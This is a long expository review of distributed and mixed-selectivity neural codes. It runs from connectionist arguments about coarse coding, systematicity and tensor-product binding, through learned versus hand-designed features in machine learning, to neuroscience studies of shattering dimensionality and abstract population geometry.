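Their main example of generalisation concerned apes and onions. Suppose each ape has a pattern of five active units, three common to all apes and two specific to that ape (the numbers are illustrative). A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening the connections from all five chimpanzee units to an "onion-liking" output by 0.2 each, so that the output reaches 1. Gorillas share three of those units, so their output rises to 0.6, although the network has learned nothing about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons dislike onions, it has to lower their output from 0.6 to 0, which it does by reducing each of their five connections by 0.12. Because three of those connections are shared, the output for gorillas falls to 0.24. As the network learns about other apes, its knowledge that chimpanzees like onions comes to depend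 more on the two units specific to chimpanzees.

In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not change the gorilla unit's. But a designer can add a mechanism that partly activates the units for similar concepts, and Hinton and colleagues admitted that such a network is hard to tell apart from a distributed one.

A local network also needs a spare unit with the right connections for each new concept. In a network of a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. A distributed network can instead form a new pattern over its existing units by changing many connections slightly.

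The two kinds of code also respond differently to damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to random "meanings" through 20 intermediate units, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, and did not wipe out any single word. With a unit missing, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. The researchers compared these substitutions to deep dyslexia, a condition caused by brain damage in which a person may read "peach" as "apricot". When they added noise to the connections and retrained the network on only some of the words, it also improved on the others. A network with a separate unit for each word would not do this. The resemblance to human patients is suggestive, but a simulation with 20 words cannot show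 that brains store words this way.

### Coarse coding

The connectionists also argued that distributed codes need fewer units because each unit is less precise. Suppose a network uses 1,000 on-off units to represent the position of a dot on a square 100 mm wide. A local code divides the square into 1,000 small tiles and assigns one unit to each. Coarse coding assigns each unit a large circular zone that overlaps at random with others, and the unit is on whenever the dot is in its zone.

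Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by how many times the pattern of active units changes as the dot moves along a straight line. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it, so larger zones mean more crossings. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy *a* follows the rule

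*a* ∝ *n* *r*^(*k* − 1)

In the example, with effects at the edges of the square ignored, the results are:

| Code with 1,000 units | Units on for one dot | Distinct patterns along a 100 mm line |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tiles | 1 | about 32 |
| Overlapping zones, radius 2 mm | about 1.3 | about 80 |
| Overlapping zones, radius 10 mm | about 31 | about 400 |

One active unit with a 10 mm radius locates the dot only roughly, but the dot must lie where all the active zones overlap, and that region is tiny. The advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Specifying an edge's position and orientation in three-dimensional space can take six numbers, and in that case doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32.

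The gain comes from using each unit more often. A unit that is on with probability *p* conveys −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. A tile, which is on one time in a thousand, conveys about 0.01 bits, and a 10 mm zone conveys about 0.2. Coarse coding uses fewer units but more impulses, the reverse of Barlow's 1972 code.

Coarse coding fails when items crowd together. If 100 dots are scattered over the square, a zone with a 10 mm radius contains about three of them on average. About 96% of the units are then on, and they stay on through most rearrangements of the dots. With a 2 mm radius, only about 12% are on, and the pattern is much more informative. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, making each zone about as wide as the distance between items present at the same time.

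The code also has to be useful to later units. Neighbouring positions activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have nearly the same effects. This suits most spatial tasks, but not those in which neighbours need opposite responses. In the researchers' example, "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. This is the XOR problem again, so some units must respond to combinations of letters. But these units need not each stand for a whole word, because one that responds to "wi" can serve every string beginning with those letters.

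Arbitrary pairings, such as the link between a word's spelling and its meaning, look like the hardest case for overlapping codes. Hinton and colleagues considered a middle layer in which each unit responds to a set of *w* words and each word activates *u* units. A middle unit supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any of its words, and a feature becomes active only if all *u* active units support it. If each feature belongs to a proportion *p* of words, the probability that a wrong feature becomes active is

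*f* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1)]^*u*

With *u* = 100, *w* = 200 and *p* = 1%, *f* is about one in two million. Each unit responds to 200 words and each word activates 100 units, so the network needs half as many middle units as words. But if each feature belonged to a tenth of all words, almost every wrong feature would become active. Like coarse coding, the scheme depends on the features it represents being sparse.

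### Do distributed codes have parts?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that connectionist codes lack parts that can combine. They began from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. It is expected if thoughts are built from parts, as sentences are from words, because both thoughts use the same parts in different places. If each thought is a single node in a network, a mind could have one without the other. Spreading each node over many units does not help, because the resulting pattern can still have no parts with meanings of their own.

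Connectionists had suggested representing a thought as a set of features such as "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that this fails when someone believes two things at once, because the features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" are the same as those for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. They accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, but argued that connectionism would then describe only the mechanism underlying thought.

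Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, replied with a way to combine patterns so that the parts can be recovered. He described it first in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and more fully in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). One pattern represents the filler, such as John, and another the role, such as the one who loves. The network multiplies every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern to get their tensor product, then adds together the tensor products for all the filler-role pairs in the sentence.

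For a small example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (2, 1) and the role of loved one (1, 1). Four units then hold the products:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mary as loved one | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **"John loves Mary" (sum)** | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mary as lover | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| John as loved one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
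| **"Mary loves John" (sum)** | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Every unit helps represent John, Mary and both roles, so no unit stands for any one of them, but a linear readout can still recover who loves whom. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, and unit 4 from unit 3, gives the lover's pattern, which is John's (1, 2) for the first sentence and Mary's (3, 1) for the second. Subtracting unit 1 from twice unit 2, and unit 3 from twice unit 4, gives the pattern of the person loved. Smolensky proved that recovery is exact whenever the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

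The method needs many units, for example 10,000 when fillers and roles are each patterns of 100 numbers. It also does not by itself solve the problem of representing two thoughts at once. With these roles, "John loves Mary" plus "Bill loves Sally" gives the same total as "John loves Sally" plus "Bill loves Mary". Smolensky discussed the same ambiguity for pairs of letters and showed that defining each letter's role by its neighbours avoids it. A role such as "lover of Mary" can itself be a tensor product, so the network does not need a new primitive feature for every sentence, but it does need even more units.

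Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that this still did not solve the problem. His side of the dispute held that John is not present as a part of the pattern (5, 4, 5, 3), and that what is not present cannot cause anything. This seems too strict, since the readout depends on John's pattern entering the sum in a regular way. A better objection is that the example is systematic only because its designer used the same pattern for John in both roles. Smolensky showed that a distributed code can have combinable parts, but not that a network will learn such a code.

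### From designed features to learned ones

A network needs a way to find good patterns without a designer specifying them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, noted that networks without hidden units, the units between input and output, can use only the coding that the outside world provides. Their method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the output error. It then adjusts all the connections to reduce that error, and the hidden units come to detect whatever helps with the task.

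In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people, and the network had to answer questions such as who someone's aunt was. It passed each person's identity through a layer of six units. The network learned a distributed code in this layer, but some of the units were still interpretable. One mainly distinguished English people from Italian ones, another signalled generation, and another the branch of the family, although the input specified none of these.

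For roughly two more decades, most practical computer vision still relied on features that people had designed. Two of the best known were SIFT, David Lowe's description of small image patches, and HOG, which Dalal and Triggs (2005) introduced in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. Both summarise the directions of edges. The HOG pipeline decided whether a window of 64 × 128 pixels contained a person:

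1. At each pixel, it compared the brightness of the neighbours on either side, and of those above and below, to find the direction and strength of any edge.
2. It divided the window into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Within each cell it added up the edge strengths in nine ranges of direction, each 20 degrees wide.
3. It grouped the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 and rescaled the 36 numbers in each block, so that a dim picture and a bright one gave similar results.
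4. It joined the numbers from all 105 blocks into a list of 3,780. A linear classifier, which works in the same way as a linear readout, then decided whether the window contained a person.

Only the last step involved learning. Other pipelines used kernel methods for that step, which implicitly expand the features into many more dimensions. Because Dalal and Triggs knew what every number meant, they could test their decisions one at a time. For example, blurring the image before looking for edges cut the share of people detected from 89% to 80% at a false-alarm rate of one window in 10,000. They could ignore whether an edge went from light to dark or from dark to light, since the colours of people's clothes and backgrounds vary so much. By plotting the learned weights over the window, they also saw that the detector relied mainly on the outline of the head, shoulders and feet. They needed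 only 2,478 training images of people, half of them mirror images of the other half, because the design already made the detector insensitive to small shifts and changes in lighting.

In 2012 a system that learned its own features beat systems built on designed features by a wide margin. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program made an error if the correct category was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 15.3% in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The runner-up, which combined classifiers trained on several kinds of designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on extra images, but averaging five networks trained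 without those images still gave an error rate of 16.4%.

Each network had about 60 million adjustable weights and learned directly from pixels. Many units in its first layer detected edges at particular angles, much like those in Olshausen and Field's experiment, while others detected patches of colour. Training produced some of the features that designers had built by hand, along with several further layers of features for which nobody had a design. However, the competition did not compare distributed codes with local ones, and the winner also differed from its rivals in depth, number of weights and computing power.

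Language processing changed in a similar way. Many programs had treated each word as a separate symbol, which made "cat" no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". A word embedding represents each word as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which a network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". They used the same arithmetic to correctly answer almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical forms. The "queen" example somewhat overstates how well the method works, because such tests usually exclude the words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king" itself.

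The objective of word2vec, the program that made embeddings popular, depends only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these products unchanged. The distances between words therefore carry information, but there is no reason for any single number in a vector to have a meaning.

### Prediction and readability

Two essays drew general lessons from results like these. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) contrasted statisticians who assume a simple model of how their data arose and interpret its coefficients with those who treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a method by its predictions on new data. He thought statisticians had relied far too heavily on the first approach. One of his examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression, a standard readable method, mispredicted survival in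 17.4% of cases, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3%.

Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, but he argued that a more accurate model gave better information about the disease, even if its workings were harder to follow. To find which measurements mattered, he scrambled one at a time and checked how much worse the forest's predictions became. His evidence was not about distributed codes, however, because the forest used the same named medical measurements as the regression.

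In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observed that researchers in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. He listed SIFT among the ideas that vision researchers had abandoned. He advised building in methods that can discover complexity, rather than what people have already discovered. This advice concerns how to design a system, and leaves open whether people can, or should, interpret what the system has learned.

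The results establish that, given enough data and computing power, features learned for a task predict better than features people have designed for it. Designed features differ from learned ones both in who chose them and in how easily people can read them, so the results do not support some researchers' further conclusion that readability does not matter, or that looking for it holds a system back. Testing that conclusion would require comparing readable and unreadable features that were both learned, with the same data and computing power. Neither the ImageNet result nor Breiman's examples made this comparison, so they leave open whether readable features have to be less accurate. The move to learned features did make models harder to check, since nobody could check 60 million weights as Dalal and Triggs had checked 3,780.

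### Language in the brain

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) extend the connectionist view to language in the human brain. They say the deep learning revolution began when researchers gave up handcrafted, easily interpretable features, and argue that neuroscientists should do something similar with the categories of linguistics. In their view, large language models and the brain have converged on the same format, a distributed code with many dimensions in which grammar and meaning correspond to distances and directions, and no single unit represents a clean concept or rule.

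They answer Fodor and Pylyshyn by noting that words can't be swapped freely. Swapping the nouns in "Tyler loves pancakes", for example, produces the odd sentence "Pancakes love Tyler". On their account, speakers and language models learn a dense set of conventions from context and interpolate between them, instead of applying rules to variables. But "Pancakes love Tyler" sounds odd because people understand it, so the example supports their account less than it seems to. The fluency of language models is better evidence, because it shows that a network can handle endless new sentences without built-in symbols. The network may still have learned something like Smolensky's bindings, however.

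Much of their evidence comes from predicting brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes to record brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. They took patterns of activity from Whisper, a network that turns speech into text, and used weighted sums of them to predict the signal at each electrode. In conversations not used to fit the weights, these learned patterns predicted brain activity far better than labels for phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) or parts of speech. The signals at many electrodes reflected both the sound of speech and the meaning of words in context.

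This is strong evidence that standard linguistic labels leave out much of what the brain represents, but it reveals little about single neurons. Rotating the network's activity space would leave the best weighted-sum predictions unchanged, so the method cannot distinguish interpretable units from mixed ones. An electrode that picks up many cells can also show mixed tuning even if each cell responds to only one feature. Nastase and colleagues cite more direct evidence from single-neuron recordings, in which cells in language areas responded to mixtures of linguistic features and were sensitive to context.

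A good match between a network and a brain can also hide differences in what they compute. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated, without errors on new examples. The simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the complicated one for about 5%. By a standard similarity measure, the network looked much like networks that had learned only the simple property. If language models and brains have the same bias, they could match closely on simple features while differing on complicated ones.

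Nastase and colleagues accept that accurate prediction does not show that the brain shares a language model's architecture or learning method, and they defend only the claim about the format of the code. They also acknowledge that concept cells, such as the Aniston neuron, seem to conflict with a highly distributed code. They suggest that language models with sparser activity, and with units arranged spatially by function as in the cortex, may help resolve the conflict.

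## The case for mixing variables in every neuron

Neuroscientists came to distributed codes mainly through recordings. The early codes only pooled the signals of many neurons, each of which could still have a single meaning. After 2000, neuroscientists developed the stronger claim that individual neurons should respond to several variables at once, because cells that read a population of such neurons can do more. This argument rests on a counting theorem from 1965, and the main dispute is over what a brain gives up in exchange.

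### From single cells to populations

In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction* (1986), Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner recorded from the motor cortex while monkeys reached for targets in three dimensions. Each neuron fired fastest for reaches in one preferred direction but also responded to reaches far from that direction, so no single cell could account for the accuracy of the monkeys' movements. The researchers represented each cell as an arrow in its preferred direction, whose length depended on how much the cell's firing rate had changed. The sum of these arrows, the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the reach.

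In a two-dimensional example, four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each changes its rate by the cosine of the angle between the reach and its preferred direction. For a reach 30 degrees above rightward, the changes are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. Adding the preferred directions, each weighted by its cell's change in rate, gives 1.73 rightward and 1 upward, which is 30 degrees above rightward. The rightward cell alone could not distinguish this reach from one 30 degrees below rightward.

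These cells are broadly tuned, but the calculation treats them as tuned to a single variable, so it does not require mixed selectivity. The "population doctrine", a name that echoes Barlow's neuron doctrine, does not require it either. Saxena and Cunningham, in *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), argued that the population is the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Ebitz and Hayden, in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience* (2021), proposed describing cognition through directions and trajectories in activity space. Both papers concern the level at which to study the brain, and a population of neurons that each encode a single variable would be consistent with either.

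The idea that mixing is useful grew out of a result from Earl Miller's laboratory at MIT. About 30% of prefrontal neurons seemed to take part when animals sorted images into categories (Medical Xpress, 2024). Sceptics doubted that the brain would devote so many cells to one task. In 2000 Miller and John Duncan answered that the same cells might also take part in many other tasks. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) put the share at about 40% for demanding tasks, and pointed out that if each task needed its own cells, a monkey's brain would be full after two or three tasks. The idea was unpopular at first, and Tye and colleagues recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of turning the cortex into porridge.

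Fusi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Barlow. In their view, a mixed neuron's activity can be interpreted only together with the activity of other neurons.

### Counting what a readout can do

Thomas Cover's 1965 paper *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* gives the number of ways in which a linear readout can divide a set of points into two groups. Suppose there are *N* points and the readout has *D* adjustable numbers, which are its weights and its threshold. If the points have no accidental alignments, such as three on a line or four on a plane, the number of possible labellings is

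*C*(*N*, *D*) = 2 Σ (*N* − 1 choose *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *D* − 1

where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*. For four points, the terms are 1, 3, 3 and 1. With two weights and a threshold, *D* is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. With three weights and a threshold, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16. These are the counts for the square and the tetrahedron in the colour-and-shape example.

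The proof adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points produces at least one labelling of the enlarged set. It produces two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight shift then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so *C*(*N*, *D* − 1) of the old labellings produce two. It follows that

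*C*(*N* + 1, *D*) = *C*(*N*, *D*) + *C*(*N*, *D* − 1)

For example, three points allow 8 labellings with three adjustable numbers and 6 with two, and 8 + 6 = 14.

The share of labellings within reach depends strongly on *D*. If *D* is at least as large as *N*, a readout can produce all of them, and if *D* is half of *N*, it can produce exactly half. For 24 conditions, the formula gives:

| Adjustable numbers (*D*) | Possible labellings | Share of all 16,777,216 |
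|---|---|---|
| 8 | 781,312 | 4.7% |
| 12 | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Pure neurons keep *D* low. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with *k* values each, which make *k*² conditions. They count the offset from the origin as a dimension, so their totals correspond to *D*. Pure neurons provide at most 2*k* − 1 dimensions, while nonlinear mixing can provide up to *k*². With ten values per variable, that is 19 dimensions instead of 100. By Cover's formula, a linear readout of the pure code could then produce at most about one in 20 billion of the possible labellings. The pure neurons still carry all the information about both variables, but a linear readout can make little use of the two in combination.

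### Random mixing and kernels

Engineers have long used nonlinear mixing to add dimensions. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt, whose original perceptron, an early learning network, had a middle layer randomly connected to the input. Suppose two inputs are each on or off. A middle neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5 fires only when both are on. Another with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5 fires only when the first is on and the second is off. Random weights produce many such neurons, each responding to a different combination. With enough of them, the points for different conditions almost always become linearly separable, so only the readout has to be trained.

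Kernel methods get a similar expansion without computing the extra dimensions one by one. For two inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*z*₁, *z*₂), one common kernel is

(1 + *x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂)² = 1 + 2*x*₁*z*₁ + 2*x*₂*z*₂ + *x*₁²*z*₁² + *x*₂²*z*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂

Describing each input with six numbers, multiplying the two lists term by term, and adding the results gives the right-hand side. A classifier that needs only these comparisons between inputs can therefore work in six dimensions while computing only one short sum and one square per comparison. One of the six numbers is the product of the input's two values, which makes XOR linearly separable.

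Random connections are enough to produce mixing, so finding mixed neurons in a brain is weak evidence that they serve a purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) describes simulations of a "reservoir", a network whose internal connections are random and fixed. About 99.9% of its 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity. A stronger case for mixing needs evidence that an animal uses the dimensions that mixing adds.

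### Dimensionality and mistakes

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues looked for such evidence in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). They analysed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two different pictures from a set of four, and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkey then saw a second sequence and had to report whether it matched the first. In others, it saw several pictures together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

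If the effects of the first picture, the second picture and the kind of test simply added up, the activity would have at most eight dimensions, including the offset, out of a possible 24 for 24 conditions. Noise makes it hard to count dimensions directly, because random fluctuations push points out of any plane. The researchers instead estimated how many of the roughly 16.8 million labellings a linear readout could produce accurately enough on trials not used to train it. This number grows exponentially with dimensionality, so they could estimate the dimensionality from it.

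To find out what a larger population could do, the researchers created additional neurons by relabelling the pictures for the recorded ones. If a cell responded to picture A when it came first, they could add a cell that responded in the same way to picture B. As the population grew, its dimensionality approached the maximum, but it stayed far lower when they removed the nonlinear part of the responses. They could also decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect. The relabelling assumes that the unrecorded neurons favour the different pictures equally, so it may overstate how diverse the real population is.

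The most important result was that dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall version of the task, although the researchers could still decode which pictures the monkeys had seen. The drop reflected a loss of nonlinear mixing. This suggests that the monkeys still remembered the pictures but had lost a format that made combinations of them easy to use.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports similar evidence from mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a new one, by an XOR rule, to choose which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the XOR combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, which makes it less likely that they had stopped paying attention. Both findings are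 still correlations. A lapse in an earlier brain area, for example, could have caused both the weaker mixing and the mistakes.

Counting labellings in this way led to a standard measure, shattering dimensionality. The name comes from machine learning, where a classifier "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. Researchers define it either as the number of labellings a linear readout can produce or as the readout's average accuracy over all the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Under the second definition, a score of 0.75 means the readout is right 75% of the time on average, not that it can make 75% of the divisions.

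### The price of extra dimensions

Extra dimensions can make it harder to generalise, as the conjunction neuron did in the colour-and-shape example. Fusi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and illustrate it with two neurons, one signalling how loud a sound is at the left ear and the other at the right. The task is to say at which ear the sound is louder. A readout trained on six noisy examples in the full two-dimensional space may draw its boundary at the wrong angle. If the brain first reduces the activity to one dimension, the difference in loudness between the ears, the same six examples are enough.

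In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (2013), Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this cost for neurons with random connections to several sources of information. The readout has to respond differently to similar combinations but consistently to noisy versions of the same one. The balance depends on each neuron's threshold, which determines the share of inputs that make it fire. If the neurons' summed inputs follow a bell curve, the correlations between their patterns of activity are as follows:

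| Share of inputs that activate each neuron | Two noisy versions of one input (correlation 0.9 before mixing) | Two inputs that share a part (correlation 0.5 before mixing) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.12 |

Mixing variables makes neurons' responses to different inputs less alike, but it does the same to their responses to noisy versions of one input. Both effects grow as the neurons become more selective. In all the realistic situations that Barak and colleagues analysed, the best compromise was for each neuron to respond to about 10% of inputs. That is far more than the 0.54% that Waydo and colleagues estimated for the human medial temporal lobe, where keeping memories apart may matter more.

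Experimental evidence also supports the trade-off. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* (2025) describes high-frequency stimulation that disrupted the cerebellum's signals to the cortex. During stimulation, the cortical activity that precedes a movement became higher-dimensional. These additional dimensions reflected a loss of structure, and a readout of the activity generalised less well to new conditions.

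Learning can also shift the balance. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from 376 neurons in two monkeys, beginning with their first session on an XOR rule. At first, the neurons' selectivity resembled random mixing. Over about five weeks, readouts of colour and shape became less accurate, while readouts of the XOR combination did not. Average accuracy over 35 divisions of the conditions, a measure of dimensionality, also fell. In Rigotti and colleagues' experiment, dimensionality was lower when monkeys made mistakes, but here it fell as they learned, so high dimensionality is not a general sign of good performance. The researchers suggest that training explains the difference, because theirs presented the whole task from the start and included an irrelevant feature, the width of the shape. Other laboratories often teach a task in parts, or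 make the same information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others, which gives an animal reason to keep encoding it.

In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) reached a compatible result mathematically, by calculating how well linear readouts generalise over a set of related tasks. The best code compresses the less informative variables when training examples are scarce and expands them when examples are plentiful.

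The objection about noise is weaker than the one about generalisation. Suppose two pure neurons each signal one on-off variable with an activity of 0 or 1. Their total squared activity averages 1 across the four combinations, and the closest patterns are a distance of 1 apart. Four neurons that each fire for only one combination have the same average, but every pair of patterns is 1.41 apart, so noise is less likely to turn one pattern into another. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) compares a wide range of codes and finds that some nonlinear mixing almost always makes communication more reliable and efficient than none. However, signalling more reliably which combination is present does not help an animal apply what it learned about one combination to another.

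### Codes that generalise and separate

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested whether one population of neurons could offer both advantages. On each trial, one of two monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the pictures, a correct response earned a reward. For the other two, it only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards for all four pictures changed without warning. Each set of rules formed a context, so the four pictures and two contexts made eight conditions. After a switch, the monkeys made errors on the first picture but then performed better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, which showed that they had inferred the change of context.

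Bernardi and colleagues measured generalisation with a cross-condition test. To test context, for example, they trained a linear readout to distinguish the two contexts using only rewarded conditions, then tested it on unrewarded ones. They averaged the readout's accuracy over every way of choosing the training and test conditions, with 0.5 as chance. Ordinary decoding tests a readout on new trials of the conditions used in training, and the readout can succeed even if the code is completely random. To succeed in the cross-condition test, it needs a code that represents the difference between contexts in a similar way for rewarded and unrewarded conditions. The researchers call a variable "abstract" if it passes the cross-condition test.

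They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before a new picture appeared, the context and the reward value of the previous trial were abstract in all three regions. The previous action was abstract only in the two frontal regions, although an ordinary readout could also decode it in the hippocampus. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the picture appeared and rose to about 0.88 afterward.

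Bernardi and colleagues then tested whether a perfectly factorised code could explain these numbers. In such a code, the eight conditions sit at the corners of a box, with one side for each of context, value and action. There are 35 ways to split the corners into two equal groups, and a linear readout can make only 7 of them without error. Three of these separate the corners by one variable, and the other four group a corner with its three neighbours. The researchers adjusted the lengths of the sides to match the cross-condition scores and simulated the box 100 times for each region. The shattering dimensionality of the real data was higher than that of every simulation.

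Their explanation is that the brain uses a distorted version of the box. The conjunction neuron also distorted the colour-and-shape square, by raising one corner out of the plane. The table shows the effect of raising the corner to different heights, with context and reward in place of colour and shape. Each safety margin is the distance from the readout's boundary to the nearest test point, so a larger margin means the readout can tolerate more noise.

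| Height of the raised corner | Margin for context in unrewarded conditions, after training on rewarded ones | Best margin for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

At a height of 0.5, the code keeps about two thirds of its margin for generalisation and gains more than half of the XOR margin available at a height of 1. Moderate distortion still involves a trade-off, but it gives up much less than random mixing does. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of distortions that scored well on both measures.

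Neurons tuned to a single variable were rare in these recordings, and the abstract codes did not depend especially on them. The results support mixing within single neurons but are evidence against the mixing being random. They also show that abstraction can be temporary. After the picture appeared, an ordinary readout could still decode context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance had fallen to chance.

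The evidence that monkeys use the abstract format is weaker. On error trials, cross-condition scores for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same regions, nearly as much in the two frontal ones. The researchers contrast the two measures because only the cross-condition drops were significant, but the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain. The data are therefore too noisy to show that mistakes affect the geometry without affecting the information.

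Artificial networks can develop a similar geometry through training. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, only these two variables passed the cross-condition test. A linear readout could still learn all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups, with an average accuracy of 96%.

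Researchers have since applied the cross-condition test to people. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that the hippocampus represented several task variables in an abstract format only after patients had learned to make inferences like the monkeys'. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026), people chased prey on a screen. A readout trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey they were chasing and 0.32 on the position of the prey they were not. A score reliably below 0.5 also indicates structure, because it means the code for the unchased prey's position ran in the opposite direction.

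### How a circuit could mix

The ordinary properties of neurons are enough to mix variables. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that receives one current signaling a cue and another signaling the context. The neuron mixes them linearly if it fires in proportion to their sum, and nonlinearly if it fires only when the sum passes a threshold that neither current reaches alone. The same neuron could do either, depending on its operating range. Nonlinear effects in synapses and in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can also produce nonlinear mixing.

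The harder problem is the number of neurons required. With *V* on-off variables there are 2^*V* conditions, and a population needs at least that many neurons to reach the maximum dimensionality. For 20 variables, that is 1,048,576 neurons. If the variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, mixing them only within each task requires 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048 neurons. Tye and colleagues therefore propose that the brain uses "gating", selecting which variables to mix according to the task. This works only if tasks rarely share variables.

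They suggest two mechanisms for gating, which may work together. One is rhythmic electrical activity. If a neuron and some of its inputs are excitable at the same moments, those inputs are more likely to make it fire, and a change of rhythm could select different inputs. The other is neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how readily neurons respond. Cells carry different receptors, sometimes on different dendrites, so the same chemical can activate some inputs and not others.

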